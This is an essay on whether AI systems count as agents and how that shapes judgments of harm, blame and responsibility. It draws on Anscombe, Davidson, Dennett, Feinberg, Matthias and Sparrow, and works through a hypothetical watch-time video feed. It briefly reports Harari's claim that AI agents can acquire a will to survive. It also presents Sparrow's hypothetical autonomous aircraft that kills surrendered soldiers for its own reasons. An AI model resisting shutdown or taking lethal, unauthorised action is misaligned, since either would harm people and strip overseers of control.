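# How the belief that AI lacks agency shapes judgments of the harm it causes

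## What is being denied when someone says an AI system is not an agent?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems choose which videos people see, sort job applications, steer taxis and write software. People disagree about whether any of these systems is an agent. In ordinary English, an agent is someone who acts, and a tool is something an agent uses. Many people consider AI a tool, and some of them conclude that it cannot harm or manipulate anybody because a tool has no aims of its own. That conclusion could affect how angry people get when an AI system plays a part in an injury, whom they blame and what rules they want. Whether the conclusion is right depends on what they mean by "agent".

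According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, the earliest recorded English use of "agent" is in a 1471 treatise on alchemy, where it meant a force capable of acting on matter. Bleach and all software are agents in that sense, but people arguing about AI do not use the word that way.

### Harari, Margaryan and the knife

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI is an agent. In a Davos speech transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he compared older technology to a knife, which a person can choose to use to cut salad or to kill someone. AI, he said, is a knife that makes the choice by itself. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about his book *Nexus*, he said that people decided what to print with the printing press and which cities to bomb with the atom bomb, whereas AI systems already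 decide who gets a loan or a job. He added that if people could anticipate everything a system would do, it would not be AI.

Harari's knife comparison requires only that the system learns and makes choices that no person dictated. In the Davos speech he also said that there is "zero evidence" that AIs feel anything, and that they are "obviously not persons", having neither body nor mind. Yet he said that AI agents can acquire a will to survive, which is hard to reconcile with having no mind.

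Anoush Margaryan's essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, *AI is not an agent* (2025), responds to a similar remark by Harari on the American television programme *The Daily Show*. Margaryan calls AI a tool mainly because it does not meet the essay's definition of an agent. On that definition, an agent acts with "forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity", meaning that it plans, acts on purpose, regulates its own conduct and can examine it. Margaryan holds that current machines do none of this. Margaryan also gives a political reason, arguing that talk of machine agency appears to move power from people to machines but really moves it to whoever designs and controls the machines.

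Much of this disagreement is about what the word "agency" means. Margaryan objects to equating what an algorithm does with agency, but this does not refute Harari's observation that algorithms make choices no one dictated. Harari, however, has not shown that a loan-scoring program has forethought.

### Four denials

Someone who says that an AI system is not an agent may be denying any of four things:

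- The system has no experience. It feels no pain or pleasure, and there is nothing it is like to be it.
- The system has no intentions. It does not act for reasons, on the basis of beliefs and desires. Acting in that way is intentional agency.
- The system has no moral agency. It lacks the capacities, such as grasping and responding to moral reasons, that make someone a fair target of blame.
- The system has no independence from the people who run it. They choose its goals, its means or both. The usual word for such independence is autonomy, and it comes in degrees.

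Experience, intention, moral agency and independence do not always occur together. A dog feels pain and goes to the door because it wants to go out, yet few people think it morally at fault for chewing a shoe, so a creature can have experience and intentions without moral agency. A soldier under close orders has all three but very little independence. A robot vacuum cleaner has some independence, since it can work unsupervised, but presumably has no experience or moral agency. People say that a company intends to take over a rival, though nobody supposes that the company feels anything. Philosophers dispute whether companies literally have intentions. If companies do, intention does not require experience.

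So Harari can be right that AI systems have some independence while Margaryan is right that they have no intentions. The two don't seem to disagree about whether AI systems have experiences, and there is little evidence on that question. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper by a computer scientist and a philosopher, Chai and Railton (2025) see little reason at present to think that AI agents have experiences, though they add that researchers understand very little about what experience is or what produces it.

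### Acting for a reason

Intention bears on whether a machine does anything at all. In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a person's reason. "I killed him because he killed my brother" gives a reason, while "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" gives a cause. The question also does not apply if the person replies, "I did not know I was doing that".

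Anscombe's best-known example is a man who works a pump handle to fill a house's tank with poisoned water. The same movement can be described as moving his arm, pumping, filling the tank and poisoning the inhabitants. If he is part of a plot to poison them, each description explains the one before it, since he moves his arm to pump, pumps to fill the tank, and fills the tank to poison them. If he doesn't know about the poison, he isn't poisoning anyone intentionally, although the inhabitants still die. The harder case is a man who knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. Anscombe held that this answer does not mark the poisoning as intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) disagrees, holding that he poisons them intentionally even though he neither intends nor desires their deaths. A company that learns of a bad side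 effect and carries on is in roughly the same position.

In 1963, the American philosopher Donald Davidson described intention in terms of causes, an account that fits machines more readily. Suppose a person flips a switch, wanting to light the room and believing that the switch will do it. Davidson held that the person's "primary reason" causes the action. A primary reason consists of a favourable attitude toward actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* reports his argument that a person may have many reasons for doing something but act on only one, and that only causation picks out which. But the cause has to work in the right way. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope, and who is so unnerved by the thought that his grip loosens. The desire caused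 the movement, but the climber did not drop the man intentionally. Anscombe rejected the causal part of this account entirely.

Suppose a person turns on a light and unintentionally alerts a burglar. Alerting the burglar is still something the person did, because the same event was intentional under another description, "turning on the light". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* says this became the standard conception: an event is an action only if it is intentional under some description or derives from something that is. On this account, a system with no intentions cannot do anything, even by accident. A lamp with a motion sensor could alert the burglar just as well, but it would not be performing an action. The step from "no agency" to "no harm" gets much of its plausibility from this result, even though the effect on the burglar is the same in both cases.

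Some defenders of the standard conception present it as an account of one central kind of agency and leave room for simpler kinds. But a less demanding account can still exclude machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory of "minimal agency" that counts bacteria as agents but excludes present machines, because it requires an agent to have a metabolism that keeps it in existence.

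### Dennett's thermostat

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways people predict what a thing will do. They take the physical stance when they use physics, as a cook does in predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. They take the design stance when they ignore the materials and assume that the thing will work as its maker designed it, as people do in predicting when an alarm clock will ring. They take the intentional stance when they treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. Chess players do this when they expect a chess computer to leave a knight alone because it knows that taking it would lose a rook.

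Dennett's thesis was that any system whose behaviour people can predict reliably and in quantity from the intentional stance really does have beliefs. He excluded objects such as a lectern, because the stance tells nobody anything new about them. Someone could say that a lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there, and correctly predict that it will not move, but they knew that already. Dennett barely admitted the thermostat. People can credit it with a few beliefs about the room and the boiler, but the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states are hardly about heat. The more it is given, such as a way to see people shivering, some geography and the job of buying its own fuel, the harder it becomes to say that its states are about anything except the warmth of this room.

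Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thought even this was too generous. If an animal waves its tentacles toward its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, a rule linking that stimulus to that movement covers all the facts, and saying that the animal wants food adds nothing. Another animal might dig in one place, give chase in another and lie in wait in a third, where all that unites these episodes is that each is a way of getting food. Bennett argued that an observer is justified in speaking of beliefs and desires only in cases like the second, which rules out the thermostat. Other philosophers also require the system to have inner states that represent the world, and for them it is far from obvious that any AI system has such states.

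Engineers want a definition they can use before anyone settles that dispute. Chai and Railton list seven capacities that a system can have to varying degrees: representing its surroundings and options, directing resources at a goal, attaching expected values to the options, choosing among them, planning and monitoring its progress, learning when results differ from expectations, and doing all this without outside control. The list does not include feelings or moral understanding. By this measure, a motion-sensitive light switch has almost no agency, while a robot vacuum cleaner that maps the room has a little, enough to count as an agent.

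### A feed that maximises watch time

Suppose a video app earns its money from advertisements. It uses a recommender system, which is software that selects and orders the videos each person sees. The software estimates how long a person would watch each available video and puts the videos with the highest estimates at the top of the feed. It then compares its estimates with the actual watch time and adjusts its internal numbers so that watch time rises. This step-by-step adjustment toward a higher score is called optimisation. One user, a student, lingers on angry political videos. The feed shows him more of them, and he watches the angriest ones longest. Within a few months he is watching until three in the morning and has stopped speaking to his sister. No engineer chose angry videos for him or for anyone else.

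The student is invented, but Harari argues that real feeds developed in much the same way. In his account, companies set their algorithms to raise engagement, meaning clicks, watch time and other measured responses, and the algorithms came to promote hatred and fear because these hold attention. He says nobody at the companies instructed the algorithms to do this or intended it. How far real feeds have behaved like this is an empirical question.

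Anscombe's question "Why?" has only a poor answer in the feed's case. The feed showed the student that video because its estimate for that video was the highest. This has the form of a reason, but it is an engineer's explanation of a mechanism. Anscombe's pumper can say what he is doing without looking to see, and the feed has no such knowledge. On Davidson's account, the feed acts for a reason only if an estimate of watch time counts as a belief and a score to be raised counts as a favourable attitude, and most people would find that a stretch. The engineers certainly intend to raise watch time. Enraging the student is an unintended effect of doing so, like alerting the burglar by turning on the light. If they find out and carry on, they are closer to the pumper who was only doing his job.

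The feed has a much stronger claim to agency under Dennett's intentional stance. "It wants him to keep watching and has learned that anger works" is a useful prediction, and it is easier to work with than a description of millions of internal numbers. Bennett's test gives a less certain result. The feed shows cookery to one person, football to another and outrage to a third, and all of these choices tend to keep the viewer watching. But a single mechanical rule, "show whatever has the highest estimate", also covers them all. I would call it a borderline case, but the word "agent" is uninformative in such cases. The seven capacities give a clearer picture. The feed represents its users, assigns expected values, chooses and learns from its errors, but it plans little and has no control over its goal.

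A language model that carries out tasks comes closer to being an agent on every account. Language models learn from vast amounts of text to produce more of it, and developers can connect them to websites and other software. Chai and Railton describe one that a person asks to buy a cinema ticket. Without further prompting, it might check showtimes, read reviews, consider what the person has liked before and buy the ticket. Each step is for the sake of the next, which is the structure Anscombe found in the pumper, and the model can even give reasons for its steps when someone asks. On Davidson's account, the decisive question is whether those reasons produced the steps. The steps vary with circumstances, so the model arguably passes Bennett's test. It shows all seven capacities to some degree, although people still set most of its goals.

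The thermostat has almost no agency on any of these accounts. The feed and the language model both have agency in the thin sense that their behaviour is directed at a goal and adjusted to reach it. A system can have this kind of agency without consciousness or understanding. Philosophers disagree about whether either system has intentions.

### From "no agency" to "no rules"

Five more terms need defining because people often confuse them when talking about damage. A harm is an effect that leaves someone worse off, such as the student's lost sleep or his broken friendship with his sister. A wrong is a breach of what one party owes another. Causal responsibility means having helped to bring something about, so even a storm can be causally responsible for damage. Blame means holding someone at fault. Legal liability is a legal duty to pay, repair the harm or accept punishment.

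Any of these can occur without some of the others. A storm harms people without wronging anyone. Someone who tries to poison a person but unknowingly uses sugar wrongs the victim, even if no harm results. Liability does not always require intention. Hornsby (1998), in *Philosophy of action applied to ethics and law*, points out that people can be responsible for an effect when nothing they did or failed to do was intentional, and gives recklessness, negligence and strict liability (liability without fault) as legal examples.

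With these terms in place, the reasoning that leads from the tool view to inaction looks like this:

1. An AI system is only a tool and has no agency.
2. Only something with agency can harm anyone.
3. So an AI system cannot harm anyone.
4. Manipulating someone requires an intention, and only something with agency has intentions.
5. So an AI system cannot manipulate anyone.
6. Society needs rules only for things that can harm or manipulate people.
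7. So society needs no rules for AI systems.

People can hold the tool view without accepting the whole chain. Margaryan accepts the first step but still wants people to question and govern the technology, warning that dependence on AI tools may exploit attention and reduce autonomy.

The chain works only if "agency" means the same thing from step 1 through step 4. For the video feed, step 1 is plausible if agency means experience or moral agency, but false if it means goal-directed behaviour. But if agency means experience, step 2 becomes the claim that only a being with feelings can harm anyone, and if it means moral agency, step 2 becomes the claim that only something that can properly be blamed can harm anyone. Both claims are much stronger than "a tool can't hurt you". People may also reach step 7 without the other steps, perhaps because they are less angry about an injury when a machine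 played a part in it. Analysing the word "agent" can't settle whether this happens.

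## Does harm require intent or an agent?

Farmers say that frost harmed the crop, and nobody takes them to mean that frost is an agent. So the claim that only an agent can harm anyone needs a defence. The best one starts from the thought that calling something harmful is a kind of accusation:

1. To harm a person is to wrong them, unless something justifies it.
2. Only an agent can wrong anyone, because only an agent can owe anybody anything.
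3. So only an agent can harm anyone.
4. To wrong a person, an agent has to intend the bad effect.
5. So only an agent that intends a bad effect can harm anyone.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held something close to step 1. Tahzib's *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle* quotes his claim that "causing harm" "entails by its very meaning that the action is prima facie wrong". An example in *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) shows the appeal of this view. A shop clerk harms Bob by refusing to hand over golf clubs he has paid for. A friend who considers giving Bob clubs but decides against it does not harm him, although Bob again ends up without clubs. The difference seems to be that the clerk owed Bob the clubs and the friend did not, which suggests that people must know who owes what to whom before they can recognise a harm.

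### Feinberg's two senses of harm

The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg used "harm" in a broad sense and a narrow one. In the broad sense, a harm is a setback to someone's interests. He wrote in *Harm and Self-Interest* that people have an interest in anything they stand to gain or lose by, such as their health, having enough money, or a long-range aim like raising a family. The narrow sense, which is the usual one in law, requires that someone "invade" an interest, and he held that only human beings can do this. But he added that an earthquake or a plague "can cause enormous harm in the ordinary sense".

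In *Harm to Others* (1984), Feinberg asked which conduct the criminal law may forbid. For that purpose, he used "harm" in the narrow sense of a setback to a person's interests that also wrongs that person. In *Taming the Beast*, a review of the book, Henberg explains that Feinberg had to narrow the idea because natural disasters and accidents also set back interests, and legislation cannot usefully forbid events such as earthquakes.

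Step 1 of the argument is true only in the narrow sense of "harm", and in that sense step 3 means only that a tool cannot wrong anyone. That could be true even of a video feed that leaves a million people short of sleep. But someone who says "it's only a tool, it can't hurt you" is predicting that the tool won't cause setbacks in people's lives.

Step 4 is false even in the narrow sense. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, quotes Feinberg's conditions for one person to harm another, which allow negligence or recklessness in place of intention. A nurse who misreads a label and gives ten times the right dose has wronged the patient without intending any harm.

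Perry would remove fault from the definition of harm. He argues that someone whose act damages another person's interests has harmed that person, whether or not the act was faulty. Fault may still be necessary for blame or legal liability. He objects that including fault in the definition rules out strict liability before anyone has debated its merits.

In the golf clubs example, what people owe Bob helps set the baseline for measuring his loss, but the cause of the loss need not be someone who owed him anything. If a fire destroys the clubs before the clerk can hand them over, Bob has lost the same clubs, even though a fire can't owe him anything.

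### Worse off than what?

Philosophical definitions of harm mostly apply to events. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* describes the two most prominent accounts. On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone if they would have been better off without it. On the causal account, an event harms someone if it causes them to be in a bad state. A flood that destroys a family's house harms them on both accounts, and so does a virus that damages someone's lungs.

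Software can also cause harm without intent. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a hypothetical hospital system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do overall but sometimes misses a tumour that surgeons could have removed. A patient with such a tumour dies. The family compares the death with what would probably have happened if a doctor had read the scan. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, so the fair comparison is with the outcomes possible under that policy. Neither argument depends on whether the software meant to miss the tumour.

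In *The Metaphysics of Harm* (2008) and later papers, Matthew Hanser argued that to suffer harm is to undergo an event, namely losing a basic good or being prevented from receiving one, rather than to be in a bad or worse state. Critics answer that losing a good is just passing into a worse state, so his account is a version of the ones he rejected. Either way, a flood can harm someone by taking away their health, and a disease by taking away their hearing. A feed can harm a user by taking away sleep, if sleep, or the health that depends on it, counts as a basic good.

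### The lost hour

The counterfactual account has difficulty with cases in which something else would have done the same damage. Suppose the student from the video-feed example sleeps for eight hours on a night without any app. On Tuesday he watches the feed from midnight until one and sleeps for seven. If the feed had not been there, he would have watched a rival app for an hour instead.

Let F be 1 if he watches the feed and 0 if he does not, and let R be the same for the rival app. He opens the rival only if he has no feed, so R = 1 − F. Either app costs him one hour, so his sleep is 8 − max(F, R). There are three nights to compare:

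| Night | Feed (F) | Rival (R) | Hours of sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| No feed, so he opens the rival | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| No feed, and the rival stays closed | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The simple counterfactual account compares the top two rows. He slept for seven hours and would have slept for seven without the feed, so the harm is 7 − 7 = 0. The rival would also have done no harm if he had chosen it with the feed in reserve. On this account, nothing has harmed him even though he is an hour short of sleep, and every company in a crowded market could use the same excuse.

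Philosophers call this pre-emption. Beckers and colleagues use an example from Ben Bradley in which Batman drops dead of a heart attack and, a millisecond later, a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so on the simple account the heart attack did him no harm. Even *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) lists pre-emption among five serious objections to the account.

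One response is to compare people with how they were before. The student was rested and now he is tired, so he has been harmed, whatever the rival app would have done. Perry prefers this historical test. It also gives a sensible answer in a case he discusses, *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway*, in which two fires joined and burned down a house that either could have destroyed alone. But Feinberg had a counterexample. A kidnapper locks up a model on the day of a pageant where she would have won a million dollars. She is no poorer than she was that morning, yet it is hard to deny that the kidnapper harmed her.

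Richens and colleagues keep the counterfactual comparison but make it more precise. They choose a default action, work out what would have happened under it, count only the cases in which the person would have done better, and weight each by its probability:

harm = sum of [probability of each default outcome × max(0, value of that outcome − value of the actual outcome)]

If the default is "no feed" and there is a 70% chance that the student would have opened the rival, the harm is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 hours.

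Counting only the losses matters because gains to other people can hide them in an average. Richens and colleagues describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rates are equal, but half the patients killed by the second treatment would have recovered without it, so it harms 10% of patients, while the first harms nobody. Similarly, a feed that led some users to go to bed earlier and kept others awake could leave average sleep unchanged and still harm the second group.

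This formula still gives zero if the student was certain to open the rival. For such cases, Richens and colleagues separate an act's direct and indirect effects. In their example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs moments before Eve would have stolen them. Alice's theft affects Bob directly, by taking the clubs, and indirectly, by stopping Eve. To find the direct harm, they assume that Eve still steals nothing, as actually happened, and that Alice doesn't either, so Bob keeps his clubs. For the student, this means removing the feed while keeping the rival closed, as in the last row of the table. The direct harm is 8 − 7 = 1 hour.

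Beckers and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using a different definition. An event harms someone if the outcome is worse than a default level of well-being and the event, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. Their test for causation allows an analyst to hold other actual facts fixed, such as the rival being closed. Suppose that well-being is hours of sleep divided by eight and that the default is a full night, or 1. The student's seven hours give him 0.875, which is below the default. With the rival closed, he would have scored 1 without the feed, so the feed harmed him.

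If the rival were more gripping and would have kept him up for two hours, he would have slept for six, so the simple account implies that the feed benefited him by an hour. Beckers and colleagues would still call it a harm, but not a "strict" harm, because what would otherwise have happened was worse. They apply the same distinction to a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence, injuring its driver, to avoid a worse crash into a stationary car. The manufacturer can admit the harm and argue that it was justified. The driver can reply that the car could have alerted him instead, and that he would then have avoided both crashes. If he is right, the harm was strict. The student could likewise say that the app could have stopped at midnight and suggested going to bed, if he would have gone.

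Beckers and colleagues object that measuring harm against a default action, as Richens and colleagues do, can miss real harms. If a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a terrible allergic reaction, the formula gives zero harm because the doctor took the default action. A company could clear itself in the same way by treating the industry's standard feed as the default. Richens and colleagues reply that the definition Beckers and colleagues use sometimes attributes harm to harmless actions and is too hard to compute for large models.

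A default level of well-being can also be abused. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a customer who leaves no tip, which harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters count on tips, but arguably not in countries where nobody expects one. If phones take an hour of sleep from almost everyone, a company could say that seven hours is now normal, and the student would again seem to have lost nothing. Anyone who sets the default at eight hours therefore has to defend that choice.

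Neither definition includes a term for intention. Richens and colleagues write about an agent's choices, but they say their analysis extends trivially to natural events, since the action variable can stand for an event instead. The definition from Beckers and colleagues already applies to a heart attack.

### Where intention matters

Some wrongs are partly defined by intention. Lying is saying something one believes to be false in order to deceive, and murder is typically killing someone on purpose. If a chatbot with no intentions gives a traveller the wrong departure time, it has not lied, but the traveller still misses the train. Philosophers dispute whether manipulation also requires intent.

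A person can be wronged without suffering further damage. In his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes a man who tells his troubles to an apparently sympathetic friend. The friend finds them ridiculous and plans to use them in a comic novel. Even if the friend never writes it, the man has grounds for complaint. Scanlon argues that the friend wrongs him by letting him go on confiding under a false impression, so the intention matters only because the conversation depended on an assumption about it.

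The most ambitious case for intention is the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, people may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even though they may not cause the same harm as a means to that end. The usual example compares two bombers. One attacks a military target, knowing that civilians nearby will die. The other kills the same number of civilians to break the enemy's morale. The doctrine permits the first raid, if the target is important enough, and forbids the second.

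This does not support the idea that harm requires intent, because the doctrine is about harms that people cause without intending them.

Scanlon thinks the doctrine is mistaken even about what is permissible. If a commander described a raid to the Prime Minister and asked whether it would be permissible, the Prime Minister would not reply that it depends on whether the commander would be aiming at the factory or at the civilians. For Scanlon, the raid is permissible if destroying the factory justifies the expected deaths, and terror bombing is impermissible because civilians are not a military target. On his view, we use the commander's intention to judge how well he reasoned. Scanlon argues that people confuse whether an act is permissible with how well the person reasoned because we can use the same moral principle to make a decision and later to criticise the person who made it.

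Cavanaugh (2014), in *Double-effect Reasoning Defended*, replies that defective agents produce defective acts. He also argues that Scanlon's account of the bombing case depends on denying that breaking civilian morale is a military advantage. Many commanders have thought it is one, and Cavanaugh suggests that this is why military law has to keep forbidding attacks on civilians. Unless Scanlon can explain why breaking morale is not a military advantage, his own principle might permit some terror bombing.

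Scanlon and Cavanaugh also disagree about a woman who hates a man in danger and would save him only to keep his money from a political opponent who stands to inherit it. Scanlon argues that she cannot simply choose to act from a better motive, so a rule that judged the rescue by her intention would require her to let the man die. Cavanaugh answers that moral rules should be written for people who can respond to good reasons. That reply is fair, but his second is weaker. He imagines "Robynne Hood", who can help the poor only by stealing, and says that by Scanlon's logic nobody could tell her not to steal without telling her not to be good. Scanlon's point, however, was that people cannot choose which reasons move them, and Robynne can choose not to steal.

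Cavanaugh's view has long been common. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, notes that many moral beliefs found across cultures seem to presuppose that intention affects what is permissible. But people's moral judgments may sometimes shape their view of what was intended, rather than the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research by Joshua Knobe showing that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it.

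Even if Cavanaugh is right, the doctrine does little to excuse the managers of the video app once they know that the app keeps people awake. They have no use for the student's tiredness, but they want him watching at half past midnight, which he can't do while asleep. It is therefore hard to say whether his lost sleep is a side effect or part of the means, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of closeness. Warren Quinn's version of the doctrine avoids this problem by making a harm harder to justify than an ordinary side effect when people suffer it because someone else deliberately involved them in something for that person's own purposes. The student's lost sleep would be a harm of this kind.

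Even if the lost sleep is only a side effect, the benefit must still be large enough to justify the harm. On plausible versions of the doctrine, the managers must also look for less harmful alternatives, such as switching off autoplay at midnight. These requirements apply to the managers and not to the feed, which estimates watch time but not sleep.

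## Who is responsible when the system cannot be?

The managers of the video app know that it keeps people awake and could switch off autoplay at midnight, so they deserve blame if they don't. Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame. The person must have been able to do something else that would have made a difference (the control condition), and must have known, or should have known, what was likely to happen (the knowledge condition). A driver who injures a cyclist during his first epileptic seizure doesn't deserve blame, because he had no control of the car. Nor does a cook who harms a diner by serving nuts from a packet that the factory labelled "nut-free", because the cook didn't know what was in it.

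Losing control does not excuse the driver if a doctor had told him not to drive, because he was in control when he decided to drive. Arguments about responsibility for AI often depend on whether the people who build and run a learning system have had a similar warning.

### The lift on the 34th floor

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that the makers and operators of learning machines often meet neither condition. With an ordinary machine, he wrote, the operating manual hands control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because exploding is not among the things candles normally do. A machine that goes on learning after it leaves the factory upsets this arrangement:

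1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it.
2. A machine that learns in use acts on rules that nobody wrote and nobody can fully check.
3. So neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it does in a particular case.
4. So neither of them is responsible for what it does in that case.

Matthias added that society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work. The result is a responsibility gap, in which blame seems due for a harm but no one meets the conditions for being blamed.

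One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses a meeting worth a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually reach the shortest average waiting time. But the lift learns by trial and error, so it has to make errors along the way, and nobody could have predicted this one.

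Harms without a culprit are not new. Matthias describes a technician who steers a Mars vehicle from Earth with a 20-minute signal delay and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is at fault, and society shares the cost through taxes and insurance. He worried that learning machines would make such cases common.

### A robot war crime

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) used similar reasoning to argue that armies should not deploy fully autonomous weapons at all. He imagined an AI-directed aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. It has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asked who should face trial when the aircraft does it.

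The programmers can say that they warned the army about the weapon's limits. They can also say that they built it to make choices they could not foresee, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. Sparrow thought it unfair to hold the commanding officer responsible for a choice that the machine really made. Officers already answer for artillery shells that land off target, but shells do not choose their targets. He also argued that the machine cannot be punished, because punishment requires a capacity to suffer. Fining or destroying a robot might satisfy a wish for revenge, but it would not punish anyone. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone who can answer for each death, so he concluded that using weapons that choose their own targets would be wrong.

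He compared the aircraft to a child soldier, who makes decisions that the commander does not control but understands too little about killing to be punished fairly.

Sparrow was writing about future machines that would act on reasons of their own. He thought the weapons of 2007 were much like other long-range weapons and raised no new problem. A video feed that shows whatever has the highest estimated watch time is more like those weapons than like the aircraft he imagined, so his argument does little to excuse the people who run it.

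### Risks taken knowingly

Few philosophers dispute that present machines are not fair targets of blame. The argument's weak step is the inference from "nobody could have predicted this" to "nobody is responsible for it".

Matthias conceded that a maker might know, for example, that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance. He thought such figures useless for assigning responsibility, because they do not guarantee that a machine will make no errors. But people are often held responsible for risks they know only as a rate. Someone who fires a rifle across a crowded square does not know whom the bullet will hit, if anyone, and a drug company may know how many patients will react badly without knowing which ones. Matthias allowed in a footnote that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. He called this "a different point", but it is central if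 makers are responsible for the risks they knowingly take.

In his example, a program looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its programmers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. A healthy patient who spends a terrible month believing she has cancer can ask them why. They can answer that a missed cancer is worse and that the alternative was no expert diagnosis at all. If that is a good answer, nobody is to blame. If they never measured how often the program raised false alarms, they were careless and can be blamed for it. In neither case is blame warranted but impossible to assign.

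Ignorance also stops being an excuse once a harm keeps recurring. The lift's maker may not have foreseen the first stranded executive, but it should have foreseen the tenth. A company that runs a feed ought to know even sooner, because it records what its users do every day.

Sparrow could accept all this and still point to a mismatch between the officer's guilt and what the weapon did. An officer who carelessly deploys a weapon that massacres prisoners is guilty of carelessness, which is a much smaller wrong than massacring them. The prisoners' families may feel that someone should answer for the massacre itself. The mismatch is smaller if the officer knew that a massacre was likely, but it does not always disappear.

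*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument on the grounds that the idea of a weapon that makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them is incoherent. The example of the child soldier suggests that the idea is coherent, whether or not any machine ever fits it.

Someone could also volunteer to be responsible. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever the machines do. This partly answers Sparrow's objection that holding the officer responsible would be unfair, at least if the officer is free to refuse. It also gives the victims' families someone to confront. But a person can agree to take the blame for a massacre without deserving it.

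Daniel Tigard went further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He argued that holding someone responsible covers several practices, including asking for reasons, criticising a person's character and imposing sanctions. When one of them does not fit a case, others may. A company can explain what its system did, apologise and repair the damage even if nobody there deserves punishment. Tigard has also suggested that correcting a machine can be a way of holding it to account. He is right that some of these practices can continue when there is no culprit. But this does not show that every harm has a culprit, and the families did not mean correcting a machine when they asked for accountability.

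John Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) makes a narrower claim that is harder to dismiss. When something terrible happens, people want to punish whoever deserves it. A robot cannot deserve punishment, and its makers may not deserve nearly as much as people want to inflict. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection to military robots. Danaher warned that the public might turn on a scapegoat, such as a junior engineer. Experiments can test how people actually divide blame.

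So there are still harms for which no one deserves a proportionate punishment, either because they followed from reasonable risks or because they far exceed anyone's fault. The duties to explain, repair and prevent a recurrence do not depend on finding someone to punish, and courts can order compensation without proof of fault.

### Evil without a mind

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), by the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, proposed a definition of agency that does not start with the search for a guilty mind. It counts a system as an agent if the system interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so. Whether a system qualifies depends on how closely an observer looks at it, which the paper calls the level of abstraction. The same program may look like a mechanism following fixed rules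 to someone who can see every line of code, but look adaptive to a user who sees only its behaviour.

Floridi and Sanders called an agent a moral agent if it can do moral good or evil, whether or not it means to. They named this "mind-less morality". Their definition covers far more things than the usual one, under which a moral agent is a fair target of blame, but they kept blame separate from moral agency. In their view, a system can be the source of an evil, and accountable for it, without being responsible for it, and the fitting response is to modify, disconnect or delete the system.

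The proposal suits the video feed quite well, because people can judge that the feed is doing something bad and ought to change before they have worked out which manager knew what. It also highlights how a feed differs from a cracked dam. Engineers who repair a dam can expect the crack to stay repaired, but those who stop a feed from showing angry political videos late at night have to keep checking it, because it may find something else that keeps people watching.

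In *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006), the American philosopher Deborah Johnson argued that computer systems are not moral agents because they have no intentions of their own to act on. But she did not think they were neutral. Designers build purposes into a system and users add theirs when they use it, so what it does combines its own power with the intentions of both groups. Two years later, she and Keith Miller argued in a reply to Floridi and Sanders that a level of abstraction that shows only the program's behaviour hides the people who made it and keep it running.

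This is a good objection to stopping at the user's view. It is less damaging to Floridi and Sanders's practical advice, since someone can disconnect a dangerous system before questioning its designers. Their word "evil" seems unnecessary, because a feed can harm people without being any kind of moral agent, and the harm is enough reason to change it.

### What a ferry company can answer for

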